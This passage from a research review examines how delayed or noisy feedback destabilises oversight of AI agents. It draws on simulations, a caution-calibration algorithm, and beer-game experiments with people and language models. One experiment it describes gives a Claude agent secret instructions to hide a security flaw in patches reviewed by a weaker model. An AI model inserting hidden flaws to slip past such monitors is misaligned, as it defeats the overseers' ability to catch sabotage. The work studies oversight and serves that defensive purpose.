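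### Sharper enforcement and a regulator that learns

Sharper enforcement raises the correction strength, so it should make a given delay more dangerous. Itkin tested this with learning agents at a fixed delay of 15 steps. When sharpness was raised from 3 to 40, the share of runs that ran away rose from 16 to 64 percent, and the share that were stable fell from 70 to 24 percent. The largest jump came between sharpness 7 and 10, where the share of runaway runs rose from 28 to 52 percent.

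The equation has an exact stability limit, but the simulated populations of learning agents became unstable gradually. Itkin gives three reasons: random exploration damps small swings, agents can move to moderate behaviour instead of jumping between extremes, and the network keeps communities from swinging in step. An institution near its limit would then see slowly worsening fluctuations, which it could easily mistake for ordinary noise.

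Itkin also modeled the institution as a Q-learning regulator that chose among six levels of force. Its reward fell as the share of radical agents rose and, more mildly, as it used more force. It acted on the same alarm, delayed by six steps. Runaway fell from 32 to 20 percent of runs, a difference of six runs in fifty, and the confidence interval includes no effect. The share of runs with smaller lasting swings rose from 32 to 40 percent. Itkin calls the experiment exploratory, so it is still unknown whether a regulator can learn to compensate for a delay that it shares with everyone else.

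### When the alarm is late and the labels are wrong

Real monitors are often inaccurate as well as late. Itkin (2026), in *Selective Control under Noisy Perception*, added a classifier that labels each agent's content as harmless, productive or dangerous, sometimes wrongly. The study tested every combination of seven delays and four error patterns, one of them error-free, in 1,400 runs with learning agents.

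Delay and misclassification had separate effects, and statistical tests found no interaction between them. The share of runaway runs was 6 percent for delays up to four steps, 16 percent at six and 30 percent at eight, with little difference among the four patterns of error. Misclassification raised what Itkin calls governance loss, which is the sum of dangerous activity that the institution misses, harmless or productive activity that it suppresses, and the cost of enforcement. The measure counts the mistakes only at "bridge" agents, which connect communities. A classifier prone to false alarms raised this loss from about 0.04 to 0.09 at every delay.

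Much of this independence is built into the model. The alarm averages what agents did, and the classifier's labels affect only how hard the institution punishes particular agents. If a company instead measured its agents' misbehaviour with a classifier, its alarm would be based on the labels, and a measure that exaggerates errors shortens the critical delay. So the study shows that delay and misclassification can be separate problems, but not that they usually are.

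### A guarantee on the average

In contrast to these simulations, *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) proves that delay does little harm in the long run. Its algorithm adjusts an agent's caution so that the agent's rate of violations approaches a chosen target.

The algorithm needs a designated safe action in every situation, such as deferring to a person. The agent rates each possible action by its usefulness, U. Several overseers, which can be weaker models, also score the actions. The penalty P for an action is the total distance between the overseers' scores for it and their scores for the safe action. The agent then takes the action with the highest value of U − λP, where λ is the level of caution. After each outcome, the algorithm updates λ:

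new λ = λ + η · (loss − α)

The loss is 1 for a violation and 0 for a clean action, α is the target rate, and η is the step size. With a target of 5 percent, each violation raises the caution level λ by 0.95η and each clean action lowers it by 0.05η, so λ stops drifting only when one action in twenty is a violation.

If reports of violations arrive at most D actions late, Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss over the first n actions is at most

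α + [(λ_safe − λ_start)/η + D + 1] / n

where λ_safe is a level of caution at which the agent always takes the safe action. The proof rests on the fact that violations stop whenever λ is at or above λ_safe. With immediate reports, λ can pass that level by at most one step. With late reports, up to D further violations may still be on their way, so the total can run over by D + 1 steps. Spread over n actions, this excess shrinks towards nothing. A delay of 50 actions adds at most 5 percentage points to the average over the first 1,000 actions, and at most half a point over the first 10,000.

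Inaccurate reports can be worse than late ones here. Random errors that cancel out also fade from the average, but a judge that consistently misses some violations can leave a permanent excess.

Overman and Bayati tested the algorithm on 300 real software issues. An agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each issue, and half the time it had secret instructions to hide a security flaw in the most thorough one. A weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reviewed each patch in ten calls, alongside four random files from the project. With a target of 5 percent, the algorithm chose a flawed patch in 5.0 percent of cases, compared with 55 percent for an agent that always used its most thorough patch. However, the patches the algorithm chose solved only 14.3 percent of the issues, instead of 29 percent.

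In a text game with moral choices, the violation rate was 10.9 percent, against a target of 10 percent. The tests used language models, but the algorithm learned of each violation immediately, so only the proof supports the guarantee under delay.

Wang and Simeone (2026), in *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control*, prove a very similar bound for a related algorithm, which adjusts how many possible answers a model includes in its predictions. They also analyze an overseer who can track only K unresolved cases at a time and never learns how the others turned out. The distance from the target then shrinks more slowly, roughly as the ratio of the longest delay to the number of rounds, raised to the power K/(K + 1). With a delay of 100 rounds and 10,000 rounds in total, that ratio is 1 percent. Ignoring constant factors, the distance would be about 10 percent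 for an overseer who can track one case and about 3 percent for one who can track three. Fairly modest capacity recovers most of the lost speed, because the number of cases the overseer must track to do so grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds.

### How a good average can contain large swings

The guarantee and the instability results are compatible because a loop can oscillate indefinitely while its average number of violations stays within a bound. Overman and Bayati bound that average, while Itkin's critical delay concerns how behaviour moves around its balance point.

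Suppose an agent commits a violation exactly when λ is below a certain level, and the target violation rate is 10 percent. If reports are immediate, one violation raises λ by 0.9η, nine clean actions offset this, and the agent commits one violation in every ten actions. If reports arrive nine actions late, λ keeps falling while the first violations go unreported, so the agent commits eleven violations in a row. The reports then push λ so high that 99 clean actions follow before the next burst. The violation rate is still exactly 10 percent, with eleven violations in every 110 actions.

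Such bursts matter more when the errors can build on each other. Eleven separate typing errors do the same harm in a row as they do spread out, but eleven bad changes to one program may build on each other, as the thirty files in the billing example did, and the eleventh might be much harder to undo than the first.

A smaller step size doesn't help in this example, because the agent switches abruptly between safe and unsafe behaviour, but it does help if violations become gradually rarer as λ rises. In that case, the expected error near the target follows the equation for periodic reviews, with g equal to η multiplied by how fast the violation rate falls as λ rises. With reports nine actions late, the swings die out if g is below about 0.165. Steps this small give the algorithm a steady path as well as a correct average, but make it slower to adjust. The bound on the average holds for steps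 of any size, so a team that relied on it alone wouldn't know if its steps were too large.

The usefulness of an old report also depends on how fast the agent's situation changes. El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, study forecasts that give a range of likely values. An algorithm widens or narrows the range as it learns, after a delay, whether earlier ranges were right. They too prove a bound on the long-run error rate. In their simulations, however, the quality of the ranges along the way depended on the delay divided by the time over which past errors remain informative. A delay of ten steps can be serious if errors become unrelated within a few steps, but minor if they persist for a hundred. The ratio predicted performance well when errors faded steadily, but less well when the process jumped between distinct states. Agents often jump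 in this way, for example when a user gives them a new kind of task, and past violations may then be a poor guide to how much caution is needed now.

Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method controls a long-run rate and is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes, for which they recommend monitoring each action. The method also needs someone to eventually establish whether each action was a violation. In the billing example, nobody would have known this until someone asked the accountant, and many of an agent's choices are never checked.

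### Two controllers on one radio cell

Late information can also cause problems between agents that share a resource. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *Taming the Agentic RAN*, studied two automated agents that manage 51 blocks of radio capacity in one cell of a mobile network. One agent protects a group of users from slow connections by raising their quota when delays get too long. The other saves energy by lowering the cap on total capacity when it sees unused blocks. A lower cap can slow the connections again, which leads the first agent to raise the quota further.

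Hashemi Natanzi and Tang claim that if two agents act on old data and each agent's moves come back to it amplified, the system enters a limit cycle, a swing that repeats indefinitely. Each agent ignores the corrections it has made that aren't yet in the data, so it keeps stepping in the same direction until they show up. In their setup, the agents act every five seconds, the data are about seven seconds old, and each step is two blocks. By their formula, the swing should be at least four blocks.

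They publish only a sketch of the proof and leave the full argument for an extended version. The sketch does not rule out the system coming to rest at the edge of its allowed range, which the full proof would have to do. They argue that the system must leave its balance point and, having only finitely many states, must eventually repeat itself, but a system at rest also repeats itself, without swinging.

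The experiment is also inconclusive. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang raised and lowered the network's load twice in each of five runs. During the second round, the cap moved by 0, 2, 0, 2 and 6 blocks. They cite the three runs with movement as support for their claim, though only one reached four blocks. They also point out that the cap stayed still when the connection agent ran alone, but that agent cannot move the cap. They never ran the energy agent alone, and it might have moved the cap simply because the load had changed. Both agents followed simple fixed rules. Testing other delays and step sizes could show whether the swings grow as the formula predicts, but Hashemi Natanzi and Tang leave this for future work.

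The same experiment included an arbiter, a program that checks each proposed change before it takes effect. It rejects a change if the quotas would add up to more than the cap, or if the same setting has changed within the last eight seconds, slightly longer than the delay. The cap's movement after the first 40 seconds was 8.4 blocks without the arbiter and 0.4 with it. The waiting rule, which is designed to deal with delay, accounted for only 11 of the 548 rejections. The limit on total quotas caused the other 537, so most of the reduction in movement probably had little to do with waiting for fresh data.

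## Experiments and field data on people who act on delayed feedback

People who control a delayed system tend to overcorrect, largely because they forget to account for corrections they have already made. The best evidence comes from a classroom game about beer deliveries, dating from the 1960s. Company records show a weaker and less regular effect, and operators of remote-controlled arms avoided overcorrecting by waiting for feedback. These people ordered beer, scheduled production or moved blocks, so the evidence applies to overseers of AI agents only by analogy.

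### The beer game

Each of four players manages one stage in the supply of beer. The factory sells to the distributor, the distributor to the wholesaler, and the wholesaler to the retailer, who serves the customers. Once a week, players take in a shipment from the stage above, fill the orders from the stage below as far as stock allows, and decide how many cases to order. Orders and shipments both take time to move along the chain, so a case arrives at least four weeks after it is ordered, and later if the supplier has run out. The factory brews its own beer and waits three weeks for it.

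A case in stock costs 50 cents a week, and a case owed to a customer costs a dollar. The team tries to keep its total cost low, but the players may not talk to each other, and only the retailer sees what customers buy. At the start, every stage holds 12 cases, and four cases a week flow through the chain. The only outside disturbance comes in week 5, when customer demand rises to eight cases a week and stays there until the end.

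In an oversight loop, the gap between the wanted and actual stock corresponds to the error, an order to a correction, and beer ordered but not yet received to a pending correction.

For *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (1987), Sterman collected 48 games over four years. The experiment appeared in a journal in 1989. The players kept their own books, and Sterman discarded games with serious bookkeeping errors, leaving 11 games with 44 players, a mix of students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and business executives. The discarded games tended to have somewhat larger swings, so the sample slightly favours good players.

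The average team paid $2,028. In a computer simulation, the best version of a simple ordering rule cost $204, using no more information than the players had. The lowest possible cost is too hard to calculate, but it can't be more than $204, so the average team paid at least about ten times what it needed to.

| Stage | Highest weekly order, in cases | Variance of orders | Week of the highest order |
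|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 8 | 1.6 | 5 |
| Retailer | 15 | 13 | 16 |
| Wholesaler | 19 | 23 | 16 |
| Distributor | 27 | 45 | 21 |
| Factory | 32 | 72 | 20 |

These are averages over the 11 games. The growth in variability from each stage to the next one upstream is the bullwhip effect. Stocks swung too, falling until a typical player owed about 35 cases and then rising to about 40 cases in hand, although customer demand had not changed since week 5.

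### Orders forgotten until they arrive

To find out what the players were doing, Sterman fitted a rule to each player's orders:

order = expected demand + α · (S′ − stock − β · pending orders)

If the result is negative, the player orders nothing. S′ is the player's target, α is the correction strength per week, and β is the share of pending orders that the player takes into account, so a player with β = 0 ignores every order until it arrives. On average, the rule explained 71 percent of the variation in orders.

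The best value was 1 for both α and β. The average player had an α of 0.26 and a β of 0.34, and only five of the 44 players counted more than two thirds of their pending orders.

Suppose a factory is 12 cases short and has an α of 0.65. If it ignores pending orders, it orders 7.8 extra cases in each of the three weeks before the first of those cases arrives, for a total of 23.4, nearly twice the shortage. If it counts all pending orders, it orders 7.8, 2.7 and 1.0 extra cases, for a total of 11.5.

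Team Grizzly's factory had exactly these values, α = 0.65 and β = 0. When its distributor's orders rose from 4 to 20 cases, the factory raised its own from 4 to 50, and it later had 69 unwanted cases in stock. Team Suds's factory had an α of 0.35 and counted all its pending orders. Its distributor's orders varied even more, reaching 50 cases, but the swing in the factory's orders was 15 percent smaller than the distributor's.

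The equation for periodic reviews gives a rough idea of why Grizzly did so badly. A three-week wait for deliveries corresponds to data two reviews old. With that delay, swings die out only if the correction strength is below 0.618, and Grizzly's was just above that. The average player's 0.26 is below the limit for a four-week wait, which is 0.445 even if the player forgets every pending order, but shortages lengthen the wait. If empty suppliers stretch it to seven weeks, the limit drops to 0.24. Players who respond to a shortage with bigger orders therefore help lengthen the delay that makes those orders destabilizing. Review queues could work the same way if overseers respond to trouble by sending more cases to reviewers who are already behind.

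After each game, Sterman asked the players to sketch what customers had bought. Most drew a large wave that peaked at between 12 and 40 cases and then collapsed. Many were shocked to see the real figures, and some refused to believe them. They had blamed their losses on erratic customers and thought better forecasts would have helped. Sterman points out that even a perfect forecast would not stop a manager who ignores pending orders from ordering too much. An overseer who causes an agent's swings could similarly conclude that the agent is erratic and correct it more forcefully.

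### When players know the demand and see the stocks

Sterman's players did not know how demand would develop, so a large order might have been a reasonable guess. Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, ruled out this explanation. Forty-four business students played in 11 teams for 48 simulated weeks. Weekly demand was equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 8, and the experimenters wrote this on a board in front of the players. In this setting, the best policy is to bring the stock to a suitable level and then pass on each order received, which adds no variability.

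Variability nevertheless grew at 27 of the 33 links between stages. The factories' orders had an average variance of 58, compared with 6.7 for a random whole number from 0 to 8. All 44 players gave cases on order less weight than cases in stock. On average, an extra case in stock lowered a player's next order by 0.24 cases, while an extra case on order lowered it by 0.03. Under the best policy, either would have lowered the order by one case.

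In a second experiment, Croson and Donohue showed another 44 students a bar chart, updated every week by the computer, of the inventory at all four positions in the supply chain. Order variability still grew at 23 of 33 links, and 42 of the 44 players still gave pending orders too little weight. The chart seems to have helped the upper end of the chain most. The average variance of orders fell from 58 to 36 for factories and from 48 to 23 for distributors, but by less than 10 percent for retailers and wholesalers. The distributors' drop may be smaller, since ratios elsewhere in the paper imply a starting value of about 39. Croson and Donohue suggest that upstream players used the chart to anticipate large orders, not to keep track of the orders they had placed themselves.

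The evidence for this improvement is weaker than the evidence for neglect. The reported p-value for the overall reduction, 0.028, is one-sided, and the two-sided value would be about 0.055. The test also treats players as independent even though teammates react to each other's orders. Katok, Hyndman and colleagues (2023) retested this result in *Replication Report for "Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect"*, as part of a project that repeated ten well-known experiments at several universities. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhao, 2025) describes the project's results as consistent across sites and in line with the originals.

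Professional experience helped only a little. Croson and Donohue also ran the first experiment with logistics managers, 16 of whom provided usable data. Variability grew at 9 of 12 links, by smaller factors than among the students, and 15 of the 16 managers underweighted pending orders. Many of the managers already knew the game, so their advantage may not come from their jobs. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026), which had language models play all four roles, cites three studies in which students and managers performed about equally well.

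### Longer delays and stronger feedback

The same neglect appears when one person is in charge of everything, so it can't be due only to poor coordination among four players who cannot talk to each other. In *Misperceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Making* (Sterman, 1989), each player alone made the investment decisions for a simulated economy. Most produced large, costly swings, even with perfect information and no time limit.

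The theory predicts that longer delays worsen performance. Diehl and Sterman (1995) tested this in *Effects of Feedback Complexity on Dynamic Decision Making* with people who managed a simulated inventory. They varied the delay before a decision took effect and how strongly the player's own decisions fed back on sales. The strength of this feedback is a property of the environment, unlike correction strength, which the player chooses. Performance relative to the best possible result fell as either the delay or the feedback strength increased.

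*A Study on Human Control in Stock-Adjustment Tasks* (Diehl, 1989), an earlier experiment on the same kind of task, found that stronger feedback worsened performance but could not show an effect of the length of the delay. People may partly compensate for a longer delay by correcting more gently, which would hide some of its effect. These experiments are stronger evidence that people handle delayed feedback badly than of any particular relation between hours of delay and size of error.

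Practice doesn't seem to cure the problem, and neither does knowing what makes the task hard. In *Boom, Bust, and Failures to Learn in Experimental Markets* (Paich and Sterman, 1993), players improved on average as they repeated a simulated market task, but complex feedback hurt experienced players as much as beginners. In *The effects of feedback format on dynamic decision making* (Atkins, Wood and Rutgers, 2002), the researchers recorded players' reasons for their decisions. The players knew which features made the task complex but could not cope with them, whether they saw the results as tables or as graphs.

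It may also be hard to identify people who are good at this. *In Search of Theories of Dynamic Decision Making*, a review of 33 experiments published between 1978 and 1997, found that task complexity mostly had significant effects on performance, while no single measure of a person's thinking or learning style explained the results. A company that wants steadier oversight would therefore probably gain more from simplifying the loop than from looking for a gifted overseer.

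### Forecasts that amplify by themselves

Orders can become more variable even if every player counts every pending case. Drezner, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2000) showed this with a mathematical model in which each stage forecasts demand by averaging recent periods.

Let L be the lead time, the number of periods from order to delivery, and p the number of periods in the average. A retailer wants enough beer in stock and on order to cover L periods of expected demand. Each period, the newest sales figure enters the average and the oldest drops out. If the newest is one case higher than the oldest, the forecast rises by 1/p, and the target rises by L/p. The retailer therefore replaces what it has sold and orders an additional L/p cases to reach the new target:

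order = (1 + L/p) · newest demand − (L/p) · oldest demand

If demand in each period is independent of the others, the variances of the two terms add up. The variance of orders divided by the variance of demand is then (1 + L/p)² + (L/p)², or

1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p²

This is a lower bound, because a retailer that also adjusts its safety stock adds further variation. In the model, stages can return surplus beer at no cost, so an order can be negative.

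With L = 2 and p = 5, the bound is 2.12, so one stage more than doubles the variance. If four stages each forecast from the orders they receive, the bound for the last is 2.12 to the fourth power, or about 20. The actual figure is about 38, even without safety stocks, because each stage's orders follow a pattern that the next stage's forecast amplifies further.

If every stage can see what customers buy and bases its forecast on that, the lead times of the four stages add up instead of compounding. With L = 8, the formula gives 9.3 for the factory. Sharing customer data removes at least half of the amplification, but much of it remains because each stage still adjusts to every change in the forecast.

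Doubling the lead time L from 2 to 4 raises the bound for four stages that forecast separately from 20 to about 227. Averaging over more periods lowers the bound. With L = 2 and p = 20, it is only 2.2, but the forecast then takes 20 periods to absorb a real change in demand. In the simulations in *The bullwhip effect* (2004), irregular deliveries made amplification worse.

An overseer makes a similar forecast when deciding how much review capacity an agent will need next month. If reviewers take a month to train and a bad week raises the overseer's estimate of the agent's error rate, the overseer will hire for that week and for a month of weeks like it. This would happen even if the overseer accounted for the reviewers already in training.

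### What company records show

Many real industries do not amplify swings in demand as the players in the game do. If they did, their production would be far more variable than their sales. Cachon, Randall and Schmidt, in *In Search of the Bullwhip Effect* (2007), found that only 39 of 75 US industries placed more variable demand on their suppliers than they faced from their customers. Wholesale industries generally amplified the swings, but most retail and manufacturing industries did not.

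Seasonality explains much of this. A toy maker knows that sales will rise in December and can build up stock from the spring, so its production varies less than its sales. When Cachon and colleagues removed seasonal patterns from the data, 61 of the 75 industries amplified swings in demand. Firms seem fairly good at smoothing changes they can predict, but much worse with those they can't.

Industry totals can also hide what individual firms do. If one brewer raises its orders in the same month that another cuts its orders by the same amount, the total doesn't change. Cachon and colleagues raised this possibility and called for data on single firms. In *Information Transmission and the Bullwhip Effect*, Bray and Mendelson (2012) then studied 4,689 public US companies from 1974 to 2008. About two thirds of them amplified the variability of demand. The average amplification was 15.8 percent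 of total demand variability, and the median was 6.7 percent.

Researchers also dispute what such figures measure. Studies usually subtract the variability of demand from that of production. Suppose demand has a variance of 10, a firm's reactions to its forecasts add 4, and its efforts to spread production evenly remove 5. Production then has a variance of 9, less than that of demand, so the firm appears to have no bullwhip effect even though it overreacts every month. Bray and Mendelson (2013), in *Disentangling Production Smoothing from the Bullwhip Effect*, developed measures that separate smoothing from overreaction. Using monthly data, they found that car makers do smooth production significantly, which is compatible with amplification elsewhere in their planning. The data are also imperfect. Jin, DeHoratius and Schmidt (2017), in *In search of intra-industry bullwhips*, note that some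 studies have to use substitutes for the orders that firms actually place and receive.

Even with these corrections, the effect in company records is much smaller than in the beer game, where the variance of orders more than quintupled between retailer and factory. Some of the gap arises because monthly and quarterly totals hide swings that reverse within a few weeks. The cost of abrupt changes probably explains more of it. Players can order 50 cases one week and none the next without paying for the change itself. A real factory that did this would pay for overtime and then for idle workers, so its managers have a strong reason to avoid such swings.

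An overseer who edits an agent's instructions is closer to the beer-game player in this respect. Changing or restoring a rule takes a minute, so only the overseer's own judgement discourages frequent, large corrections.

### Moving, stopping and waiting

Some people have handled delay well without being trained to. In the early 1960s, engineers expected that operators on Earth would one day control machines on the Moon, with about 2.6 seconds between sending a command and seeing its result. In experiments at MIT, published in 1965 as *Remote Manipulation with Transmission Delay*, William Ferrell had people use a remote-controlled mechanical arm to grasp and move objects with delays of one to about three seconds.

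Ferrell's operators soon began to make one movement without relying on what they saw, wait until the delayed picture showed the result, judge the remaining distance, and move again. The arm did not swing back and forth around its target, but the work was slow because each movement added another delay. With a three-second delay, a task that needed ten movements involved about 30 seconds of waiting. Task time could therefore be predicted fairly well from the number of movements and the length of the delay.

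Waiting works because each correction then responds to an error that already reflects all earlier corrections. None are still pending, so the operator can't forget to account for them. In the equation for periodic reviews, waiting makes the data current again but increases the time between reviews.

Making one large correction and then waiting for the reports to reflect it can work better than making a small correction at every review. In the earlier example, the agent asks 10 questions too many a day and the team's reports are two reviews old. When the team corrected for 80 percent of the reported error at every review, the swings grew. If it makes the same correction once and then skips two reviews, the error falls from 10 to 2 and stays there until the fourth review, when the report first shows the improvement. A second correction brings the error to 0.4. With corrections of 30 percent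 at every review, it took until the ninth review for the error to stay within one question of the target.

But the arm in Ferrell's experiment stayed where the operator left it, whereas customers in the beer game keep buying while a player waits, and a working agent keeps acting. An error that doubles every ten hours would more than double during a twelve-hour wait. The strategy also requires the overseer to know how long to wait, which is easy when the delay is always three seconds but hard when a change to an agent's instructions has no visible effect until the next task it applies to. Pausing the agent makes the conditions more like those in Ferrell's experiment, but the agent gets no work done while it is paused.

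In Ferrell's later experiments, published in 1966, the control handle pushed back with the force that the distant arm had felt a few seconds earlier. The push moved the operator's hand, which sent a new command to the arm. Operators could ignore an outdated picture while they waited, but not an outdated push, and control became unstable. An automated monitor that changes an agent's permissions as soon as a late report arrives is similar to the handle, because outdated feedback triggers a new command before anyone can decide to wait. Sending the report to a person first lets that person wait before changing the permissions.

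### Several levels of overseers

Suppose an automated monitor blocks an agent's risky actions. A team lead sees how many actions it blocks and adjusts its threshold once a week. The company's security office sees how often team leads tighten their thresholds and revises the general rules once a month. In one week, an unusual task makes the agent take slightly more risks. The monitor blocks more actions, and the team lead tightens the threshold. At the end of the month, long after the task is over, the security office sees that thresholds were tightened more often and adds a stricter rule.

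Like the beer factory, the security office reacts to other people's reactions, which are late and may already be exaggerated. It could do better by looking at the agent's own record of actions, as the factory would by looking at what customers buy. The variance formula suggests that this would reduce the amplification but not end it.

Each player in the beer game has a separate stock to fill, but the team lead and the security office are correcting the same error, like the two bathers who share hot water. Each must therefore count the other's pending corrections as well as its own. Sterman describes a similar situation in commercial construction and other markets, where competitors see the same shortage and all start to build without knowing the others' plans, so there are too many buildings by the time they are finished.

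The experiments suggest that a shared list of recent changes wouldn't be enough to make overseers account for pending corrections. Sterman's players had their past orders written down in front of them and still gave them too little weight. An overseer might also need a rule, such as having to state, before each new correction, what the last one should have achieved by now.

The analogy with the beer game fits best where corrections to an agent add up like orders for beer, as cuts to a spending limit or successive changes to a threshold do. But telling an agent twice to ask before deleting files has much the same effect as telling it once. Overseers can also often withdraw a correction before it takes effect, whereas players of the game have to accept everything they have ordered.

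Beer game players can also count their stock exactly, and adding beer always increases it. Overseers often have no exact measure and no correction that reliably works in the right direction, so the players' results probably understate how badly people would do at overseeing agents.

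## Experiments with language models running delayed systems

Language models that manage a delayed system make some of the same mistakes as people. They give too little weight to orders they have already placed, and teams of them produce the bullwhip effect. The best recent models incur far lower costs than human teams, but identical runs of the same model can end very differently. Because the models in all of these experiments do the work themselves, the results apply directly to agents that must wait for the effects of their own actions, but only by analogy to models that oversee other agents.

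### Four copies of a model in one supply chain

Long and colleagues gave each role in the beer game to a separate copy of a language model. Each week, every copy received a short description of its situation, including its stock, the cases it owed, the latest order from the stage below and its own last order. It replied with the number of cases to order. Customers bought four cases a week at first and then eight, as in the game with human players. Long and colleagues ran the same 25-week game 30 times for each of three models, with identical demand and instructions.

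| Model | Mean cost | Highest cost in 30 runs | Standard deviation, as a share of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | $3,927 | $8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | $4,026 | $8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | $1,585 | $2,847 | 26% |

The worst run with GPT-5 mini cost more than twice the average, although the game was unchanged. The model with the lowest costs in the game was also by far the smallest, so size alone doesn't predict how well a model handles delay.

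Long and colleagues compared the models with more than 100 Georgia Tech students who had played the game in teams. Over 20-week games, the student teams' costs averaged $3,207. The best model configuration, which had a spending limit and live data on customer demand, had costs of $652, or 80 percent less. The paper's text identifies the model as Qwen-3 4B, but the table with the result labels it Qwen2.5 3B Instruct, so it is unclear which model produced the result.

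A few teams with very high costs also pull up the student average. The 11 teams in the comparison paid between $696 and $8,785, with a median of $1,735. The best configuration still paid less than all of them. GPT-5 mini without any aids paid $2,142 on average, a third less than the student average but more than the median team. Comparing the model's average with the student median slightly disadvantages the model, because its average includes some bad runs, but the result suggests that unaided GPT-5 mini was no better than a typical student team.

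Older models did much worse. GPT-4o mini paid $7,093 in the 20-week game, more than twice the student average, and Llama 3.3 70B paid $11,743.

### Differences that grow between identical runs

Long and colleagues use the term "agent bullwhip" for the way small differences between identical runs grow. To measure it, they take the orders that one stage places in the same week of every run and calculate their variance. They then compare this with the variance for the stage below:

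amplification = Var(orders of stage k in week t) / Var(orders of stage k − 1 in week t)

A ratio above 1 means the runs differ more at stage k than at the stage below it. Suppose that in week 15 of five runs the retailer orders 8, 8, 9, 7 and 8 cases, while the wholesaler orders 8, 6, 12, 4 and 10. The variances are 0.4 and 8, so the ratio is 20. Agent bullwhip can also occur over time, when the variance for a single stage grows from one week to the next.

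The ordinary bullwhip effect concerns changes in orders from week to week within one game. A factory that ordered 50 cases in week 10 and none in week 11 of every run would show a large bullwhip effect but no agent bullwhip, because its orders would be the same in every run.

In the 30 runs with Qwen-3 4B, the retailer's orders differed little between runs, the wholesaler's differed more, and the distributor's and factory's differed most. These differences widened as the weeks passed. Much the same happened when Long and colleagues held customer demand at four cases a week throughout. A jump in demand set off the swings in the human games, but here the models' own randomness was enough to cause them.

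Delay helps these differences persist. If the retailer happens to order ten cases instead of eight in one run, the wholesaler ends the week with less stock and may expect higher demand. It orders more, and the extra beer arrives weeks later. By then, the agents in that run have different stocks and unfilled orders from those in other runs, so they would order differently even if they made no further random choices.

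Long and colleagues also analyse a simplified supply chain, in which each stage aims to hold θ times its forecast of weekly demand, in stock and on order. The forecast gives the newest order a weight of λ, and a random error with variance σ² disturbs the target each week. If an error raises this week's order by one case, it lowers next week's by one, because the extra case is already on its way. The retailer's orders therefore vary by 2σ². Every later stage adds its own errors and multiplies the variance it receives by at least

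Γ = 1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ² / (2 − λ)

If deliveries take two weeks, θ is typically 3. With λ = 0.2, Γ is then 2.6, and the variance of the factory's orders is at least 56σ², or 28 times the retailer's. If deliveries take four weeks, θ rises to 5 and the variance of the factory's orders rises to at least 183σ². The agents in this model already count every pending order, so learning to count them would not be enough to remove the agent bullwhip. Long and colleagues present the model as a benchmark and don't claim that language models follow its rule.

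### Why a majority vote did not help

A common way to make a language model more reliable is to ask it the same question several times and use the most frequent answer. Long and colleagues tried this with 10 and then 100 answers for each order. The runs still differed widely, and extreme orders still occurred. Using the median answer gave similar results.

They conclude that voting cannot repair the model's poor ordering policy, because asking the model 100 times mostly repeats the same faulty reasoning. For example, the model overreacts to shortages and neglects pending orders.

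This can't be the whole explanation, because a consistently poor policy would produce the same poor orders in every run. Some randomness must remain after the vote. If a model is almost evenly split between ordering 8 cases and ordering 20, the winning answer can differ between runs even with 100 votes. The delayed supply chain then amplifies the difference. Voting would work only if it made nearly every decision the same in every run, which is hard when a game contains 100 decisions.

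### Spending limits, extra data and training

A budget cap, which stops an agent that has run out of beer from placing an enormous order, worked better than voting. In 20-week games, it cut the average cost by 25 percent for GPT-5 mini and 41 percent for Llama 4 Maverick. In 25-week games with Qwen-3 4B, it cut the average cost by 22 percent and the worst result by 45 percent, and the standard deviation fell from 26 to 12 percent of the mean.

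The cap in the 25-week games was twice the total customer demand, which a real company wouldn't know in advance. Long and colleagues acknowledge that a loose cap offers little protection, while a tight one can keep an agent from responding to a real change.

Sharing live customer demand with all four agents also helped every model. Costs fell by 18 percent for GPT-5 mini, 25 percent for Llama 4 Maverick and 7 percent for Qwen-3 4B. Long and colleagues then added five weeks of demand history and an analysis of its volatility. This cut costs for the older GPT-4o mini by 69 percent, compared with 38 percent for live demand alone. The stronger models did worse with the added data than with live demand alone, but Long and colleagues don't report by how much.

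Giving the models data on stocks and pending orders helped little and often made the bullwhip effect worse. This is surprising, since the main mistake people make in the game is neglecting pending orders. Long and colleagues suggest that extra information distracts stronger models. Or the models may have drawn the wrong conclusion from it. Just after demand jumps from four to eight, a five-week history makes demand look volatile, and an agent that expects volatility may build up stock it doesn't need.

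The wording of the task also affected costs. When Long and colleagues asked agents to minimise a weighted average of shortage and storage costs instead of total costs, GPT-4o mini's costs fell by 44 percent. But GPT-5 mini's average rose from $2,142 to $2,620, and that of the model they call Qwen-3 4B rose from $728 to $1,236, although they describe the effect on stronger models as negligible.

Further training gave the best results. Long and colleagues had one shared model play all four roles in many simulated games with random demand. After each group of games, the training made an order more likely if the costs that followed it were lower than those that followed the same role's orders in the other games. In the standard 25-week game, Qwen-3 4B's average cost fell from $1,585 to $952, and its worst result from $2,847 to $1,353. The demand pattern in the test differed from those in training,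 so the model had learned more than one fixed sequence of orders. The experiment didn't test whether it could handle longer delays than it had trained on.

Training a separate model for each role on that role's own costs made the team perform worse than no training. Long and colleagues attribute the successful version's better results to cost information from the whole supply chain. However, that version also rewarded each role for its own later costs, which had worked better than rewarding the whole team's result. Its main advantage may therefore have come from a single model learning from all four positions.

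### Models as stand-ins for human players

Other researchers use the beer game to test whether language models can replace human subjects, so in their experiments a model succeeds if it makes the same mistakes people do.

*Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested two weaker models, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1, and two stronger ones, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5. Demand varied randomly between zero and eight cases, as in Croson and Donohue's experiments, and each combination of models played 32 games of 20 weeks. In every combination, orders became more variable upstream, and the agents gave pending orders less weight than stock, as people do.

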